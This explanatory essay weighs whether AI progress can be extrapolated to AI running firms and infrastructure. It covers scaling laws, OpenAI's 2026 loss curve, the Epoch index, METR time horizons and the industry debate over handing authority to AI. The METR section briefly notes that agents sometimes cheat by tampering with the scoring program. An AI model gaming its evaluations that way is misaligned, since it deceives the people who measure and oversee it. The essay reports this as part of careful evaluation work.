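# From predicting text to running supply chains, research and infrastructure: how far current AI progress can be extrapolated

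## The argument from text prediction to running organisations

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do AI agents, which can write and run code, search the web, send emails and place orders with little human help. These systems still state falsehoods, sometimes very fluently. Yet many of the people who build them, and many who forecast their progress, expect their successors to manage production, negotiate for firms, direct research and run infrastructure.

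There is no long record of language models running large organisations, so the expectation rests on extrapolation from things people can measure now. In its strongest plain form the argument has five steps:

1. **Measured ability is rising fast.** On tests of coding, mathematics, science and office work, new models do markedly better than the ones they replace.
2. **The rise will continue**, at least for several years, because its causes will.
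3. **The ability carries over from computer tasks to management.** A system that can finish a long software project can also, perhaps after a lag, run a warehouse or a sales department.
4. **Errors become rare enough to tolerate, or something catches them** before they do much damage.
5. **Organisations hand over authority.** Owners, boards and regulators let the system decide as well as advise.

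If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of being true, given all the steps before it, the whole chain has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so five likely steps can still lead to an unlikely conclusion. This calculation slightly understates the conclusion's chances, though, because firms don't have to wait for step 4 before they take step 5. A company with cheaper rivals might hand over decisions to AI while errors are still common.

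### Who makes the argument

Published versions of the argument rely mostly on steps 1 and 2. Julian Schrittwieser, who works at Anthropic and earlier helped build the game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, published one in September 2025, when talk of an AI bubble was common. According to PPC Land's *ai researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, Schrittwieser compared that talk with the first weeks of COVID-19, when the scale of the pandemic was already "obvious from extrapolating the exponential trends" and most commentators missed it. The comparison works well for step 1, but it can be used for or against step 2, because epidemics grow exponentially only until they run short of people to infect. Epidemiologists know roughly where that point lies, but nobody has an equivalent figure for AI.

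Benjamin Todd makes a fuller case in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which 80,000 Hours first published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. Todd traces recent progress to four causes: training bigger models on more text, teaching them to reason, letting them think for longer about each question, and building software around them so that they can act. He argues that all four should keep working until at least 2028. After that, chips, electricity and researchers get harder to add, so progress will slow unless AI is doing enough of the research to sustain it. Todd very roughly puts the chance of AI with transformative effects within a few years at 40%, and he warns that such figures can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

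On step 3, Todd is more cautious than his title might suggest. He thinks a model able to do year-long coding tasks could likely do messier knowledge work that lasts days or weeks, which is a much shorter span. Running a firm is messier than most knowledge work and continues for longer than a few weeks.

The boldest statement of step 5 comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In *My excellent Conversation with Sam Altman* (2025), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that it would be shameful if OpenAI were not "the first big company run by an AI CEO". When Cowen suggested that this might mean parts of the company, such as the finance department, Altman answered, "No, the whole thing." Asked when AIs would mostly run one significant division, he said "some small single-digit number of years". Altman offered this as a thought experiment for designing his company, and it is better evidence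 of what he is aiming at than of whether steps 3 and 4 hold.

### From the next word to the next action

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text such as "The warehouse held 40 crates, shipped 15 and had 25 left." It reads as far as "had" and gives every token it knows a probability of coming next. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (billions of internal numbers) to make the actual next token, "25", more probable, and repeats this process for trillions of tokens. A model that can subtract can give nearly all the probability to "25", while one that has learned only that numbers tend to follow "had" must spread it over many numbers. Training a model to predict text therefore partly trains it to work out whatever the text depends on. It does not train the model to produce true statements, because the model also learns to predict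 common mistakes in the text. This is one source of the false statements known as hallucinations.

A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, because it may well continue a question with more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore train it further on instructions and good replies. They also ask human raters which of its outputs are more useful, and adjust the model to produce more like them. This second method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that scored well.

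From about 2024 developers began to get large gains from another kind of reinforcement learning. They give the model a problem with a known answer, such as a mathematical puzzle, and let it write out a chain of reasoning. If the final answer is right, they adjust the model towards that kind of reasoning, and repeat. 80,000 Hours explains that earlier attempts failed because models made so many mistakes at each step that they seldom got near a right answer, which left little to reinforce. Once models were good enough to succeed sometimes, progress was quick. In 2023 GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with a PhD in the field can mostly answer and others can't, even with half an hour to search Google. In 2024 OpenAI trained a related model, GPT-4o, to reason in this way. The resulting model, o1, scored 70%, about the same as people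 with a PhD in the field.

The last component is tools. An agent is a language model run in a loop with software that can act for it. A user sets a goal, and the model writes a plan and then a command, such as a request to look up how many crates are in stock. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model revises its plan and writes another command, and this repeats until it reaches the goal or stops without reaching it. The model still produces only tokens, but the software can now use some of them to take actions such as placing purchase orders.

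Reliability per step matters a great deal in such a loop. If each of 20 steps has a 90% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. 80,000 Hours uses this arithmetic to explain why agents can seem useless for years and then suddenly become useful. The same arithmetic is a large part of why people who make the argument worry little about step 4.

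### The objection that it only predicts tokens

"It only predicts tokens" is an accurate description of pretraining. It is slightly less accurate for a finished model, because later training has pushed the model towards tokens that people found helpful or that led to right answers. It has also been a poor guide to the limits of what models can do. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave the example of an object on a table that moves when someone pushes the table. He believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. According to 80,000 Hours, within a few months GPT-3.5 could say what would happen to the object with some consistency, and GPT-4 could do so easily.

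In a more careful version of the argument, a model that imitates human writing should level off near the best human writing, because past that point it has nothing left to imitate. This seems right about pretraining alone. It applies much less to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a correct answer scores well even if no human could have written it. In October 2026 AI systems solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, which had no human solutions to copy.

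So no one has found a ceiling, but that doesn't mean a given kind of training will produce a given ability. To learn good judgement about suppliers, a model needs either text that records such judgement or feedback that rewards it. Much of what a good plant manager knows never gets written down, and the feedback is also a problem.

### What a manager does that a test question doesn't ask for

A buyer for a chain of toy shops must decide in August how many units of one toy to order for Christmas. The sales director wants full shelves, while the finance director wants as little cash as possible tied up in stock. No formula sets the right trade-off, so settling it is part of the buyer's job. The result comes in January, and even then it is hard to interpret. Unsold toys could be the result of a bad order, or of a rival's surprise discount after a sensible one. The supplier has its own interests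 and will quote a higher price to a buyer who sounds desperate. Once the toys have shipped, the buyer can't cancel the order.

Answering a test question differs from running an organisation because somebody has already fixed the goal, marking takes seconds, the question doesn't change in response to the person answering it, and a wrong answer loses one mark. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2026, makes a similar point about chief executives, who first have to work out what deserves their attention. The effects of their choices show up over months or years, and even then they often can't tell whether they chose well.

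The difference matters for training as well as for testing. Reinforcement learning needs a great many scored attempts. A computer can test thousands of attempts at a coding task in an afternoon, whereas the toy buyer has only one Christmas a year to learn from. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei states a general rule: the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it, because a way of checking answers is in effect a training environment. Wiblin calls the density of feedback perhaps the single best predictor of where AI improves fastest. He also attributes the lead in coding to commercial priorities. AI companies have worked harder on it than on any other skill, partly because programmers are expensive and partly because code helps the companies build the next model.

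Developers can also generate training data from tasks whose answers can be checked. They can give a model 100,000 mathematical problems, keep only the solutions that pass the check, and train the next model on those. They can't filter corporate strategies this way because they have no comparable check for them.

People disagree about how much this weakens step 3. 80,000 Hours considers long tasks whose results can't be verified the best reason to doubt AGI by 2030, but also gives reasons to think AI will overcome this obstacle. Training on some tasks can improve performance on others. For example, o1 got better at legal reasoning, although OpenAI doesn't seem to have trained it for that. Judging a strategy is also easier than inventing one, so AI models can grade one another's attempts, though this takes more computing power. Agents can also train in a simulated supply chain that scores them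 every few seconds, but what they learn may not carry over to a real one. As Wiblin notes, models are improving at messy work too, but the doubters have a fair point about the evidence, because no existing test can show whether the gap between messy and clean tasks is closing or widening.

### Doing the tasks and holding the decisions

The argument has a modest version and a strong one, and people switch between them without saying so. In the modest version, AI does most of the tasks, such as forecasting demand, comparing suppliers and drafting contracts, while people set the goals, approve large commitments and can stop the AI. In the strong version, AI makes the decisions, including how to commit money and which conflicting goals to favour, and nobody reviews most of what it does. Steps 1 to 4 could all be true even if only the modest version comes about.

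In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejected the idea of AI governing society and distinguished it from AI completing a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He was responding to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), which described a belief among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their favourite comparison is the self-driving car. They say that insisting on a human driver makes little sense once statistics show that self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers do.

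AI drivers can be compared with human drivers because anyone can count crashes per mile, and the miles add up quickly. Mergers and factory closures have no such count, and management mostly lacks the feedback a board would need to make the same comparison. The case for handing decisions to AI is therefore strongest where outcomes are easiest to check.

Others in the industry object to the handover itself. Mills quotes Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, as saying, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Castro reports that Altman, a year after wanting an AI to run all of OpenAI, called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Altman's two positions are compatible if one company is run by an AI, but it is harder to see how they would be if most companies were.

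Firms that adopt the modest version will also be under pressure to move towards the strong one. Suppose a software engineer spends half the week coding and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The week's work now takes 55% of the time, so output rises by about 80% rather than tenfold, because the other half still goes at human speed. Similarly, if a firm automates its tasks but leaves decisions to people, its managers become the slow part. They may then approve what they no longer have time to examine. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, has a similar fear, that people will remain formally in charge of finance and politics but no longer understand them.

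Whether organisations will give way to that pressure depends on people, and the evidence so far is mostly about attitudes. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball says the industry has largely accepted AI taking increasing control of companies and governing bodies because it thinks this is inevitable, not because it approves. He urged his lecture audience to reject that view, and reworked the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026). What the industry thinks is inevitable is weak evidence of what a hospital board or a grid operator will agree to.

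### Where each step meets evidence

Nine cases bear on the five steps, most of them on more than one.

| Case | Steps | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's record of falling prediction error | 1, 2 | Whether better text prediction follows a steady law, and what it buys |
| The length of task AI can finish, as the evaluation group METR measures it | 1, 2 | How fast ability grows, and on what kind of task |
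| False statements and errors over long tasks | 4 | Whether errors fade, build up or get caught |
| The Beer Game, a simulated supply chain | 3, 4 | Ordering under delay, with other firms in the chain |
| AI agents in charge of small businesses | 3, 4 | Open-ended management with real money |
| AI agents that bargain | 3, 4 | Dealing with parties who have interests of their own |
| Research in mathematics and inside AI companies | 1, 3, 5 | Whether skill at checkable problems extends to directing research |
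| Factories, data centres and power grids | 4, 5 | What operators let AI control, and behind which safeguards |
| Earlier forecasts by extrapolation | 2, 5 | How often trends held, and how long adoption took |

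## OpenAI's record of falling prediction error

Pretraining adjusts a model to predict the next token, so the most direct way to track its progress is to test how well each new model predicts text outside its training data. AI companies have long done this privately. In November 2026, OpenAI published its results for models going back to GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT in 2022. These results can be used to test steps 1 and 2 on prediction error, the quantity that pretraining reduces.

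### From probabilities to log-perplexity

That quantity is called log-perplexity, cross-entropy loss, or simply loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to compute it. A tester looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each, and averages the results. Suppose a line of code starts with "return" and continues "total / count".

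| Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| total | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| / | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| count | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The three values add up to 2.30, so their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.77. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of about 2.15, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens each time. If a better model gave "total" a probability of 0.50, the log-perplexity would fall to 0.54. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would score 0, but no model can do this, because the programmer could just as well have written "sum" as "total".

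### Why researchers expected a smooth fall

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell along smooth curves as they increased model size, training data and computing power. Some of the curves held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind then trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and fitted a formula to the results:

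L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss on new text, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from having too few parameters. A sets its size, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. B and b do the same for the error from having too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, a at 0.34, B at 410.7 and b at 0.28. Later refits of the same data give somewhat different constants, but the curve has the same shape.

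With these constants, the error from having too few parameters shrinks like this:

| Parameters | Error from model size | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.354 | |
| 10 billion | 0.162 | 0.192 |
| 100 billion | 0.074 | 0.088 |
| 1 trillion | 0.034 | 0.040 |

Each tenfold increase removes a little over half of what is left, so each one reduces error by a smaller absolute amount than the one before. Halving both kinds of error takes about 7.7 times as many parameters and 12 times as much data. The computation required grows roughly with the product of the two, so it rises about 90-fold, and the next halving multiplies it by 90 again.

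The formula relates loss to resources and does not include time, so it supports step 2 only conditionally. Loss will keep falling if companies keep multiplying the resources they use, or find methods that get more out of the same chips and data.

### The change of pace in 2026

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures as part of a proposal that AI developers agree on common limits to the pace of development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data, and that progress in prediction is therefore the main thing to track.

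OpenAI tested all 13 models in the record on one fixed set of code from its own code base, which it keeps out of training. It used private code because models trained on the internet have often already seen the questions in public tests, or close variants of them. Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for AI developers, explains that gains on such tests can reflect memory more than understanding.

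Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. The typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the right token therefore rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it. By these fits, log-perplexity fell by about 0.07 in the roughly three years before February 2026 and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it.

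Someone who extended the old line in January 2026 would have expected prediction error to fall by about 0.02 by November. The actual fall was seven times as large. The extrapolation was too cautious in this case, but a miss of that size is a problem for anyone who wants to read a rate of progress off a chart.

The size of the break is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a report from a Swedish news site, METR puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The steep part of the curve is based on nine months of data and only some of the 13 models. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports Ord's concern but doubts it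 in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase.

The same post raises a more specific problem, which is that OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o in 2024. Its larger vocabulary tends to produce fewer and longer tokens, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If a model's errors on a file add up to 70 and the file has 100 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.70. If the new tokenizer cuts the same file into 90 tokens, the log-perplexity rises to 0.78, even though the model predicts the whole file just as well. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the curve before 2026 looks flatter than it should and the break looks too sharp. But a switch in 2024 can't by itself have caused a steep fall in 2026.

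Prediction errors also can't be compared directly between companies, because their tokenizers differ. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token without making them any better (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

### Catching up or speeding up

The cause of the break matters more for step 2 than its exact size. The most mundane explanation comes from gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong. *gw's Shortform* argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI also had far more computing power by then than its earlier models had used. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, similarly described a model from around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. gw presents this as the default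 explanation but doesn't claim that it is certainly true.

If gw is right, the steep line is partly a backlog clearing, and a company can clear a backlog only once. Data from Anthropic fit this reading fairly well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), by Jared Kaplan of the 2020 scaling laws, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve on December 4. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat, so Anthropic had no backlog to clear.

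It still seems to show one, though, so catching up may be only part of the explanation. Another possible explanation is that AI now speeds up AI research, in which case the faster rate could last or even increase. OpenAI's chart can't separate these explanations because it plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see the same points plotted against the computing power used in training. If the 2026 models lay on the old curve, more computing power would be enough to explain their lower loss. If they lay below it, OpenAI's methods or data would have improved.

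Whatever the cause, the new trend can't stay linear for long. From a log-perplexity of 0.7, a fall of 0.156 a year would reach zero in about four and a half years. Loss has to level off before then, because part of the code is unpredictable and keeps the minimum above zero. Ability won't necessarily level off too, since it is only loosely connected to loss.

### Why better prediction doesn't translate directly into better work

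Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity enters a window of about 0.68 to 0.7, but in the passage Davidmanheim quotes, he adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". At the 2026 rate, a company's models would cross that window in about seven weeks. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. We therefore can't yet use a forecast of loss to predict what a model will be able to do, including whether it could run a warehouse.

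Log-perplexity is an average in which every token counts equally, but the success of a job can depend on very few of them. Suppose a purchase order has 1,000 tokens, one of which is the quantity. Model A gives a probability of 0.99 to each of the routine tokens and 0.10 to the correct quantity. Model B gives 0.98 to each routine token and 0.90 to the correct quantity. Model A has the better log-perplexity, 0.012 against 0.020, but would probably order the wrong amount. Real differences between models are seldom this lopsided, but a token that matters a great deal to the buyer can still have little effect on the average.

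A second reason is that loss describes the model after pretraining and, as Kaplan notes, leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Lorica attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning.

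The test set also consists of code. A model that predicts OpenAI's code better has probably improved at other things too, and Raschka is fascinated by how well log-perplexity still tracks the performance people notice in practice. But this correlation comes from past models, most of which people have judged on chatbot and coding work, so it gives little reason to expect the same for supplier negotiations.

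### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the missing break

Checking whether progress in ability sped up along with progress in prediction requires a measure of ability that works for both old and new models. A single test rarely does, because the best models eventually all score near 100%, which hides the differences between them. The research group Epoch AI addresses this problem with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

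The method gives each model an ability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and a steepness, s. It predicts the model's score on the test as 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))). A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%, and a much stronger one should score close to 100%. The method finds the values of C, D and s that best match all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still get comparable ability numbers if other models share tests with each of them. The calculation uses no information about release dates or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

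The trend in ECI looks very different from OpenAI's loss curve. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024. Yet OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period of almost three years that includes this acceleration. The loss then fell steeply in 2026, but according to METR, neither ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI), introduced in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), showed a break in trend.

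The index has weaknesses that could hide a break in the trend or create a false one. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares ECI to IQ. In both, the modelling assumptions fix the size of a point, so a rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same improvement as one from 140 to 150. The 2024 acceleration also appears in METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can finish, but the paper suggests that a flaw shared by the two measures might explain it. The tests also lean towards programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify, and most of a manager's decisions are of that kind.

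The trend looks less like a law when the index is broken down by company. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong, nostalgebraist observes that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no acceleration then, but had one of about the same size, roughly a doubling, in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both, and reached Anthropic later. On this view, as on gw's view of pretraining, a smooth-looking rise consists of separate jumps at separate companies, and step 2 depends on new kinds of jump continuing to appear.

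On December 5, 2026, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested an explanation for the mismatch between loss and the indexes. Techkoll reports that they published it as a research note, a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its full reports. They think models differ both in how well the base model predicts and in how efficiently the finished model uses extra output tokens, for instance to reason at length before it answers. ECI and MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so a model can score higher by using them better even if its log-perplexity has hardly changed.

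According to the note, the balance between the two has shifted in OpenAI's models. That would fit a pattern in which gains came mostly from longer and better reasoning until 2025, and from rapid improvement in the base model after that. The indexes could then rise at a similar pace in both periods, but for different reasons. Researchers could test this hypothesis by capping the number of tokens each model may write. If it is right, the 2026 break should be much clearer in the scores obtained under the cap.

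## METR's measure of how long a task AI can finish

A point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has no meaning outside the index, so a gain of 14 points doesn't show whether AI is closer to running a warehouse. METR uses a more familiar unit, hours of human work. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run AI agents on the same tasks, and work out the task length at which each agent would succeed half the time. They call this length the agent's 50% time horizon. METR chose to measure length because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains. METR's chart of time horizons against release dates has become the best-known evidence for steps 1 and 2.

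### How to measure a time horizon

The current public set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions, such as "implement this function", and a program that scores the result.

METR first pays professionals, who average about five years of experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task typically gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so successes after one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable measurement and uses an expert's estimate instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

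Next, METR runs the agent six times on every task. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent got a good score by cheating, for instance by tampering with the scoring program. METR then fits this curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes, and p is the chance that the agent succeeds. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when p is 50% and 1.386 when p is 80%. α is higher for more capable agents, and the log-odds fall by β each time the task length doubles. Solving for t gives a 50% horizon of 2^(α/β) minutes and an 80% horizon of 2^((α − 1.386)/β) minutes.

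Suppose an invented agent gets these results:

| Human time | log₂ of minutes | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2 | 94% | 2.75 |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 85% | 1.73 |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 43% | −0.28 |
| 256 minutes | 8 | 21% | −1.32 |

The best straight line through the four log-odds starts from α = 4.28 and falls by β = 0.712 per doubling. The 50% horizon is 2^6.01, or about 64 minutes, and the 80% horizon is 2^4.06, or about 17 minutes. METR itself fits the curve to individual runs rather than averages, and gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones.

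The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often misread it as the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent with a two-hour horizon can consistently succeed on some two-hour tasks and consistently fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

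A thousand one-hour problems do not add up to a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. Similarly, a year of routine purchase orders is mostly a short task done many times, whereas moving a factory to another country is one long task in which early choices limit later ones. An agent with a short time horizon could therefore take over much routine management.

### The trend since 2019

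In March 2025, METR reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. It revised the measure in January 2026, raising the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, down from 165 days with the old tasks.

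No model had improved in the meantime, so the difference came from the measurement. On the new tasks, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, which makes the line between them steeper. The new result is only partly independent of the old one because the two sets share 155 tasks, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out.

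Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the figures in METR's data file for models released since then and shortly before. The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
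| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Apr 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

METR first put Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the figure to about 12 in March after finding a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones (METR, 2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, noting that the test has few very long tasks and that METR more often had to guess how long those would take people.

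The shallow slope of the curve makes this worse, because a small change in the success rate moves the horizon a long way. Opus 4.6's two horizons are a factor of ten apart, so its log-odds of success fall by only about 0.41 each time task length doubles. If it had succeeded on 60% of 12-hour tasks rather than 50%, with the same slope, its horizon would have been almost 24 hours.

Which model looks best also depends on how much reliability the user needs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% horizon is about half that of Opus 4.6, but its 80% horizon is longer, although the intervals overlap a lot. In a post on the limits of the method, METR (2026) warns against treating the 80% figure as a separate measurement. The curve has only two parameters, so getting better at very hard tasks can flatten it and lower an agent's 80% horizon. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that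 the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

### Running out of long tasks

METR described Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least 16 hours" because only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's test take people at least that long. METR's website now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The test is nearly saturated, meaning that the best models are almost too capable for it to measure.

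The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks, which the chart's most important points depend on. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which used only the tasks with measured times, found none longer than 18.5 hours.

By June, METR was relying on other evidence. In its summary for Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) says that 38 of its hardest software tasks were not enough to set an upper limit on the model's ability. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic.

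In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated the chart. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates. Models still did worse than people on the tasks that needed judgement.

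METR (2026) compares Claude Mythos 5.2, also from November, in words, calling it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR based this judgment mainly on one task, in which the model tries to speed up the training of a small language model, and on what Anthropic told METR.

### Extending the line

If horizons double every D months, going from a horizon h to a target T takes D × log₂(T/h) months. A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month, so going from 12 hours to a month of work is a factor of 13.9, or 3.8 doublings. The same calculation gives the other rows below, counting from the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

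| Target | Doublings | At 7 months each | At 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A work week (40 hours), 50% success | 1.7 | 12 months (early 2027) | 6 months (August 2026) |
| A month (167 hours), 50% success | 3.8 | 27 months (spring 2028) | 14 months (spring 2027) |
| A month (167 hours), 80% success | 7.2 | 50 months (spring 2030) | 26 months (spring 2028) |
| A year (2,000 hours), 50% success | 7.4 | 52 months (mid-2030) | 27 months (spring 2028) |

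The first row allows a rough check. GPT-6 Astra had reached a task length of about a work week by November 2026, sooner than the 7-month pace predicts. The check is rough because METR measured Opus 4.6 on the old tasks and Astra on the new ones.

The third row matters more to a firm than the second. Few owners would give a month-long job to a system that fails half the time, and raising the success rate to 80% takes nearly as many doublings as going from a month to a year. METR doesn't publish horizons for 99% success because measuring them would require many more tasks.

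Errors in the starting point matter less than the choice of pace. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the dates for 50% success slip by the time 1.2 doublings take, which is about four months at the faster pace and eight at the slower. Switching from the faster pace to the slower delays the date for the year-long task by 25 months.

The shape of the curve could matter more than either. METR found that an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. Using the later data, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found four curves that fit about equally well but give very different forecasts.

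METR rejects an S-shaped curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. That is a fair reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it is weak evidence that there isn't one. If horizons followed an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, they would never reach the 2,000-hour task. But they would still grow at 99% of the full exponential rate at 12 hours and 96% at 40 hours, a difference too small to detect in METR's data.

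### Two reanalyses

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve fitted to the data. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Outside that range, the straight line was roughly right. Their model also predicted results left out of the fitting better than METR's did.

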